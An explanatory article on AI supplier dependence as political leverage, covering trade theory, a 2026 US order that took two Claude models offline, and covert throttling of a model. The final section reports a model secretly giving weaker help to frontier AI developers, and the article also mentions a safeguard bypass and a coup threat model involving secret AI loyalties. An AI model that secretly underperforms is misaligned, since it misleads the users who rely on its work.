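# Dependence on a dominant AI provider as a deterrent to resistance

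## How dependence on a supplier can discourage resistance

Many firms and governments now do part of their work with artificial intelligence that they use over the internet. An outside company trains the model and runs it on machines that it owns or rents. These machines need specialised chips, which only a handful of firms can design or make. Whoever controls the supply of models or chips can cut it off or make it worse, and a customer who knows this may hesitate to oppose the supplier. Economists and political scientists have debated this kind of power since the 1940s, mostly in relation to trade, oil and banking.

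The *provider* is the company that supplies models, cloud computing or chips, and its *home state* is the government whose law it must obey. *Dependence* is the loss a customer would suffer if supply stopped, even after turning to the best substitutes it could get. *Leverage* is the most burdensome demand the customer would accept rather than lose supply. *Resistance* includes refusing a demand, enforcing a law against the provider or its home state, moving to a rival, or joining others who do any of these. A threat can be used to keep someone from acting (*deterrence*) or to make them act (*compellence*).

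### Wide access and wide control

If a company's leaders or a head of state tried to use advanced AI to dominate everyone else, millions of people and dozens of governments might together be able to stop them if they also had capable AI that did what they asked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appeals to something like this hope in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls "democratized access" the best path forward and contrasts it with AI whose benefits or control lie with a few. But people can have access to a model without having any say over whether that access continues.

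*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI could do their work. It names three dangers: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access by a few people to the capabilities that matter for a coup. Sharing capabilities with several independent parties would help with the last danger, but less so if they depended on the would-be usurper's servers. The usurper could then cut off their access, and would have the most reason to do so just when they needed it.

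A supplier can also decide whose instructions a hosted model puts first. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions. Under the revision of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Root-level instructions, the top tier, still come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them.

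Few customers would object to most of the rules in that tier. In its March account, OpenAI described them as mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. Users can change a good deal below that tier, including tone and point of view. But OpenAI decides what belongs at the top. In October, as Mowshowitz notes, it moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level. That gave users more freedom, and the company could use the same process to take freedom away. OpenAI has accepted some limits on its power. For instance, it promises never to use system messages (instructions that it adds to a conversation itself) to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

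OpenAI points out that the Spec does not cover the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A provider that wants to stop a customer can close the account without instructing the model to disobey.

### Three layers and two switches

How fast a supplier can do harm depends on what it supplies, and a supplier of AI models can do it fastest. Most business customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to machines run by the provider or a cloud company. The provider can start refusing those requests at any moment, for one customer, one country or everyone. It can also throttle the service, reducing its speed, volume or quality without telling the customer. Open-weight models are the exception, because users who have downloaded the trained parameters can keep running them on their own hardware. The developer can withhold only future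 versions.

Cloud computing, the layer below AI models, provides rented processing, storage and office software. A cloud company can suspend an account about as quickly as a model company can, and the customer may lose access to its files, email and databases. Contracts often promise notice, which helps, but a large organisation may need months to move its data and rebuild its programs elsewhere, so thirty days' notice may prevent little of the damage.

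Chips are much slower. A chip already in the customer's building keeps working after the manufacturer refuses to sell another one. The refusal hurts over months and years, as hardware fails, demand grows and competitors buy faster generations. (This holds for chips the customer owns. If the chips sit in someone else's data centre, the customer has a cloud dependence, whatever the brochure calls it.)

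Each layer of supply also depends on the one below it. An open-weight model frees its user from the model company, but the user still needs chips to run it. The model company may rent its machines from a cloud company, which buys chips from a manufacturer. A customer who has arranged a second model may still have both models running in the same data centres.

At every layer, both the provider and its home state can cut off service. The provider may stop serving a customer over a breach of its terms, a commercial dispute, or an objection to how the customer uses the product. The home state can order the provider to stop whether or not the provider wants to, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order that took two Claude models offline. Their motives differ. The provider loses revenue and some of its reputation for reliability when it cuts a customer off. The home state bears little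 of that loss directly, and it may want things no company would ask for, such as a change in another country's foreign policy.

Providers based in the same country are not fully independent alternatives. A European ministry that divides its work among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is fairly well protected against a dispute with any of these companies. But because all three are American, it has hardly any protection against a dispute with the US government.

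### Hirschman on influence through trade

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of such power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He separated two ways in which trade can make a state more powerful. The first is that imports supply it with goods useful in war. The second, the "influence effect", arises because any sovereign state can interrupt its own trade. Barry Eichengreen (2026) describes this effect as a dominant state's ability to structure trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. The partners then have a reason to keep the dominant state content, even if it never threatens anyone.

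Hirschman argued that the strength of this influence depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, and on how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped. He also argued that producers and regions in the partner country that lived off the trade would press their own government to protect it. This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A hospital group that has built its records system around one model would lose the model's work if the supplier cut it off, and would then spend months rebuilding. The firm that built the system will be among the first to advise the group against provoking the supplier.

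Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with eastern and southeastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany paid above world prices for the region's exports. Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary to gain influence, although some readers have taken him to mean only that Germany was buying it. He also denied that the relationship had to start from a plan. Germany had first turned to these countries before Hitler took power, because both it and they were debtors with weak currencies. He thought that even perfectly "harmless" trade between large and small countries contained latent elements of power. On this account, an AI company could gain political power over its customers simply by selling them a good product.

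The size of a country's economy doesn't reliably show how much power it has over its trading partners. Ernest Liu and David Yang, economists at Princeton and Harvard, tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China exerts outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. However, a measure of a country's overall trade can miss a dominant position in one product, which is what worries users of American AI.

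### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman's account deals mainly with pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) looked at the networks through which money, goods and information travel. Such networks tend to grow unevenly. Newcomers connect to the participants who already have the most connections, because that is where the other users are, and eventually most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the hubs also give leverage to the states that have authority over them.

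Their best illustration is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, which was itself created to avoid dependence. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system, MARTI. Other banks in Europe and America worried about relying on a competitor's product, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. It had become a hub through which the United States and its allies could later monitor payments and shut banks out.

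Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control over a network's hubs. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to exclude others from a hub, or penalise them for using it, when they have no practical way around it. The "panopticon effect" (after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else) is the ability to collect information from the traffic that passes through a hub. Both require that the network runs through a few hubs, that the state has physical or legal jurisdiction over them, and that it has laws and agencies that let it use its position. Where the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, states have to act together. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States met the conditions for both effects in financial messaging, provided its allies agreed. On the internet, it could oblige companies to hand over information, but it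 had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off.

Their theory is about states. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition could include a provider acting on its own behalf.

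AI only partly fits Farrell and Newman's argument. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a law firm can change models even if no other firm does. Farrell and Newman expect little of this power in commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and a market with several good hosted models and some downloadable ones is at least a little like that. The argument fits advanced chips better because buyers have very few suppliers to choose from, although the hubs are in more than one country. The United States designs most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and the most advanced of those factories use Dutch machines. The argument also fits models better if the home state is seen as the party able to cut off access, because competing American companies all answer to the same government.

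With AI, surveillance could matter more than exclusion. People put drafts, legal advice, source code and plans into hosted models. Unless the customer has special technical or contractual protection, the provider can inspect that material, and the provider's home state may be able to compel it to hand the material over. Farrell and Newman observe that such information helps a state understand an adversary's intentions, counter its moves and negotiate with it. An opposition that uses its opponent's model to organise has therefore exposed a good deal of information about itself before it acts.

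### Wagner's objection

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory to show that unequal dependence does not imply political influence for the less dependent side. This challenges the argument so far, which has assumed that a supplier can get its way if the customer needs it more than it needs the customer. Influence requires that trading economic benefits for political concessions leave both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. Whether it does so does not depend on how unequal the relationship is or which side is more dependent.

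Suppose a model is worth 10 more to a customer than its best alternative. If the provider already charges 10 more than the alternative, the customer gains nothing from the deal, so a threat to end it is empty. If the provider charges only 6 more, the customer gains 4, and the provider could demand a political favour that the customer would pay up to 4 to avoid. But the provider could have raised the price by 4 instead, so demanding the favour means forgoing revenue. This makes sense only if the provider values the favour more than the customer minds granting it. A strong bargaining position therefore gets the provider a better deal, but does not determine whether it takes the benefit as money or obedience.

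Wagner's argument refutes the idea that dependence automatically produces obedience, but it is weaker where its assumptions fail. Wagner assumes that both sides know everything relevant, and he warns that a supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power when consumers face an interruption, as they did with oil. An AI customer may have agreed to a price before it rebuilt its operations around the model, in which case the cost of leaving has risen but the price has not. Wagner also assumes that the supplier gives up its own money to get a concession. When a provider's home government threatens to cut off the company's foreign customers, the company would lose the money, so the government may demand concessions that the company would never have thought worth the lost revenue.

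### When a customer gives in

Whether a particular customer complies with a particular demand comes down to a comparison of expected costs. If it resists, it faces some probability of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss a cut-off would bring. If it complies, it pays the cost of the demand and still faces some probability of a cut-off, perhaps a smaller one. It does better to comply when

$$C < (p_{\text{resist}} - p_{\text{comply}}) \times L$$

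where *C* is the cost of the demand, *L* is the loss from a cut-off, and the two probabilities are the chances of a cut-off after resisting and after complying. (The right-hand side is also the customer's breaking point, from which the formula for leverage follows.) For deterrence, *C* is whatever the customer gives up by not acting, such as the value of enforcing a law.

Suppose a customer would lose 2 by complying with a supplier's demand and 10 if the supplier cut it off. If the chance of a cut-off is 0.3 after resistance and zero after compliance, the expected loss is 3 from resisting and 2 from complying, so the customer complies. If the chance of a cut-off after compliance is instead 0.2, the expected loss from complying rises to 4, which is 2 from the demand and 2 from the remaining risk. The customer then resists, even though the supplier's threat and the customer's dependence are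 the same as before. The break-even point is a 0.1 chance of a cut-off after compliance.

A threat to cut off service must therefore come with an assurance that customers who comply will keep it. A supplier that cuts people off erratically frightens its customers without giving them much reason to obey. If the chance of a cut-off is 0.9 whether or not a customer complies, the customer is very likely to lose the service and has nothing to gain by complying.

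It is hard to assure a customer that complying will protect its service, because both the provider and its home state can cut that service off. A provider can sincerely promise to keep serving a cooperative customer, and the home state can still order a cut-off a week later for an unrelated reason. The home state's own promises do not ordinarily stop the provider from changing its terms or retiring a product. The chance of a cut-off after compliance includes both of these risks, but not the risk of further demands, which remains because a customer that gives in is as dependent as before. If complying with the first demand would invite a second that also carries a loss of 2, the total loss from complying is 4, and resisting, with a loss of 3, becomes the better choice.

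A supplier that can monitor what its customers are doing can punish those who resist and spare those who comply. This widens the gap between the probability of being punished for resisting and the probability of being punished despite complying, even if the threatened punishment is no more severe.

The rule covers one customer deciding alone. Resisting as a group might change the calculation, because a provider can afford to lose one account more easily than half its revenue. The chance of a cut-off could fall, for example, from 0.3 for a lone resister to 0.1 for each member of a large group. If a cut-off means a loss of 10, and complying means a loss of 2 but removes the risk of a cut-off, each member's expected loss from resisting is only 1, so every member does better to resist. But each has to believe that the others will join, and if they organize on the provider's own systems, the provider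 may learn of the plan in time to deal with them one by one.

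## The American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest and most capable Claude models from general use, the first time any government had forced a company to do this with an AI model. Customers everywhere lost access for about nineteen days. European politicians quickly called it a "kill switch", which fairly describes what the US government can do. The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington can use that power to get something from other countries.

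### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked anything that looked like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defenders, could use it. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

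At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. That evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

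Lutnick wrote again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline for everybody. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

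On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own apps and API. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds took a little longer. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still talking to the government about the other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

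### The argument about the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Lutnick's letter cited a somewhat different fear, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*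 (Reuters, 2026), which was based on a copy of the letter.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws found with it were minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that no provider could yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and that recalling a product over one of them would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable than Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

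If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 away denied an attacker very little. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but he didn't make that evaluation public.

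Many people suspected another motive for the export order. Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, took the order as proof that the decision had been right.

### An export licence for a conversation

An export control normally stops someone from sending something abroad. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would need. The government had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

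Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain listed countries, which is a strange basis for the rule because it also covered people from countries not on the list, such as Canadians and Danes.

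It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. The rule makes sense for a blueprint or a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Fable 5's weights never left the machines that Anthropic used to run it, and users only sent requests and received answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it.

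Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that the government might reply with, that access to a model amounts to releasing the technology because a user can train a rival on the model's answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. But the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access through a chat window one.

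Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority "plausible". He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building or using cyberattack tools. However, Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the two models as a whole rather than to particular kinds of answer.

The models went offline without a court ruling on whether the order was lawful. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later. The law may therefore not protect a customer's service in time, since the provider will probably comply before contesting an order and a court may not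 rule until the interruption is over.

### Why everyone lost access

The order applied based on nationality, which Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify in real time. An internet connection shows roughly where a user is, but a French engineer in Chicago looks the same as an American one. Business accounts are even harder to check because the provider may see only requests from a company's software, not which employee made them. With penalties threatened and no time to build a checking system, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by taking the models offline for everyone.

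In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that officials wanted the models down for all users from the start. As evidence, Christakis points out that the voluntary withdrawal they first requested would have applied to Americans too. However, officials lacked a law that let them order this. Export controls cover foreign persons, but they provide no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency with a largely foreign source, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. On this reading, the order specified nationality because export law distinguishes people by nationality.

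Customers who bought access through another company lost it too. Microsoft's GitHub had added Fable 5 to its Copilot programming assistant on the day of release, but announced on 12 June that it had suspended the model across all versions of the product (GitHub, 2026). The licence requirement applied to access through any intermediary. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company could breach such a rule if an internal tool or automated agent passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

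Using servers outside America would not have protected customers either. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that American jurisdiction generally applies to the technology and the company, wherever the hardware is. A bank in Nairobi that used Fable 5 through a local data centre would have been as exposed to the order as one that used servers in America.

### What users lost and what they got back

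Anthropic's other models stayed online. Copilot users could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, and rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also available. Most customers therefore lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Abdillahi observes that few institutions depended on either model in their operations.

Evidence of actual disruption is limited. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) describes sessions failing while they were running. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their production work stopped mid-task, and that users had no contractual remedy. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the most advanced model and that researchers had been studying it. None of these accounts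 quantifies the damage.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace because its users wanted it for the same abilities that worried the government. Those users included people who find and repair flaws in widely used software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Fable 5 had changed slightly when it returned in July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, Fable 5 told the user and handed the work to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of other problems, including refusals of basic biology questions. (At launch, Anthropic had also weakened some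 of Fable 5's answers about building AI models, for its own reasons.) Subscribers could at first spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model and would soon have to pay extra for it. Anthropic doesn't attribute that limit to the government.

The company also promised designated government agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a "significant" allocation of computing power, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments in more general terms. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that the letter set no criteria for doing so, offered no hearing or appeal, and gave Anthropic's customers no protection.

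### The reaction abroad

The European Commission responded mildly. On 14 June its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and the Commission said measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

French politicians were much angrier, and they agreed across party lines. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, said that a country that relied on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella on the far right demanded faster support for Mistral, the French AI company, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of a digital colony. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the suspension the arrival of a long-threatened kill switch. It recommended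 that public bodies favour European suppliers, that Europe build up its own computing power and frontier research, and that French laboratories recruit the foreign engineers whom the order had shut out of their own employers' models.

In Britain, Carns and the former security minister Tom Tugendhat treated the order as a sign of national decline. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI capability was now the central question for British defence. In a post that Rennolds collected in *'Wake-up call'*, the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back, and then called for Dutch models.

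African governments had no part in the dispute and, in Abdillahi's account, learned of it from the news. She argues that switching to Chinese models, which are often cheaper, would replace one foreign dependence with another, and that African models and computing could take five to ten years to build. She therefore puts negotiating as a bloc first, as the only remedy that could work as quickly as decisions about access were being made.

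The G7 leaders met at Evian in France that same week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for the French industry. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he was meanwhile discussing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others how Europeans might get the models as "trusted partners". By 25 June, Brussels had held talks with the White House over access.

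### A cut-off without a demand

The United States demanded nothing of France, Britain or Kenya, so the episode is not a clear case of coercion against foreign countries. None of them could have conceded anything on 13 June to get the models back. The customers it cut off, including its own citizens, had done nothing to provoke it. Since good behaviour had not protected them, they had reason to arrange a substitute.

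Anthropic, by contrast, did face a demand. It refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, complied when they ordered it to, and brought the model back online after more than two weeks of talks, a new classifier and a set of promises. This was compellence of a provider by its home state. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have to weigh the risk of another shutdown. It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up, because Anthropic says some of the commitments built on nearly two years of joint testing with the government, and Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

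Other American companies saw what had happened. On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners. OpenAI might have agreed to this without the order. But Kessler later made a deterrent threat to providers when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route for showing new models to the government.

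In the first three weeks, the foreign reaction was nearly all talk. European leaders called for independence while asking Washington for access. The EU's large technology sovereignty package was not a response to the order, because the Commission had published it on 3 June, nine days earlier. The clearest act of resistance was Legion LegalTech's lawsuit in an American court. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also pressed Lutnick for his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access.

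But three weeks is too short for a fair test. A country can't train a leading model in that time, and access came back before most customers had much reason to move. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Russia revived its own system, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. If the June order has a similar effect, the effect will show up in budgets and contracts over several years.

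The partial restoration is better evidence than the blanket shutdown of how access could become a tool of influence. From 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 if she worked for an American company on Lutnick's list, but not if she worked for a French hospital. A government that can admit organisations one by one, and remove them at any time, can favour those that cooperate. Allies noticed this possibility early. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the differential treatment. Even after the controls ended, foreign members of Glasswing were waiting on talks between Anthropic and the US government. No published account indicates that Washington asked them for something in return, so the list shows only how such a reward might work.

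### An ordinary safety measure or a precedent

Christakis makes the best case that Europeans misread the order. A government heard that someone could get around the safeguards on a powerful model and moved to take it down, which is close to what European regulators say they would want to do. He doesn't defend the secrecy, the deadline or the failure to warn allies. He allows that officials may have overreacted or acted out of hostility to Anthropic, but argues that hostility to an American company is not an attack on Europe. He adds that giving up the models in protest would mainly hurt European hospitals and banks, which need help finding their own weaknesses.

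Whether the order was sensible depends partly on what a government should control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two approaches. Officials could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. By that test, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 is close to decisive against the order. Or they could act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if competing models have it too, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. That approach would justify the order, but also similar orders against several of Anthropic's competitors. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for any. This selective treatment is the hardest fact to reconcile with an ordinary safety measure.

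The order may have set a precedent, whatever the motives behind it. Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that if giving a foreigner remote access to a model is an export, the Commerce Department could apply the same reasoning to many other AI products sold over the internet. They also give a narrower reading, in which the department is concerned only with the offensive abilities of these two models. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later his commerce secretary imposed a licence requirement on two of them by letter.

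The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while leaving Americans free to use it at home. American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad or left foreign markets, so users in friendly countries got worse tools too. Abdillahi fears a repeat with AI, in which Americans get the full model and everyone else a lesser one. The government had largely dismantled the encryption controls by 2000, after researchers published the methods, programmers gave away working code, and companies complained about lost sales. European countries pressed for relief together and got it first. African countries, which had done little to shape the settlement, benefited later.

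A hosted model is easier to control than encryption was. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could run it and pass it on, but ordinary users of Fable 5 had no copy. Open-weight models can still be copied and shared this way, and they are improving. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards turned off. A foreign security team that lost Mythos 5 could run Kimi K3 on its own machines without American permission, but it would have a noticeably weaker tool.

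## Model companies that weakened or withdrew service to competitors

Anthropic set up Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to give weaker help to people who seemed to be building frontier AI, without telling them when it did so. The policy was unrelated to the government order that soon took the model offline. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days of the release. The case is an unusually well-documented example of throttling by a leading AI company. In 2025, Anthropic had also openly withdrawn service from the programming software maker Windsurf, OpenAI, and companies with Chinese owners.

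### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model. The policy covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the original passage the next day. The passage gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and supply the text a model first learns from), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips.

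The passage listed three ways of making the model less effective on such requests. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, so it differs from what the user wrote. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it runs to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small set of weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

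With any of these methods, the user gets what looks like an ordinary answer from Fable 5. For biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation, Anthropic instead switched to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Users who know about the switch can complain, rephrase the question or go to another supplier. If the answer is made worse without notice, they may spend a week looking for the mistake in their own code.

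Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share overall, but it could be a large one for the customers concerned. If those organisations used the model about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. (If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be 3%.)

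Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, reports that early prototypes of a method for making a model fail discreetly caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

### Anthropic's reasons and its retreat

Anthropic had to justify both limiting this kind of help and hiding the limit. It said it limited the help because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the ones most willing to break those terms. After the complaints began, a spokesperson gave Fortune an additional, national security reason, saying the company didn't want Claude to help foreign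 adversaries optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic gave a more practical reason for the secrecy in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, and Anthropic could ship it quickly with few false alarms. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that if every block comes with a notice, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notices stop. The provider then has to block a much wider range of requests to be safe, which catches more innocent users.

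Many AI researchers were furious. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly.

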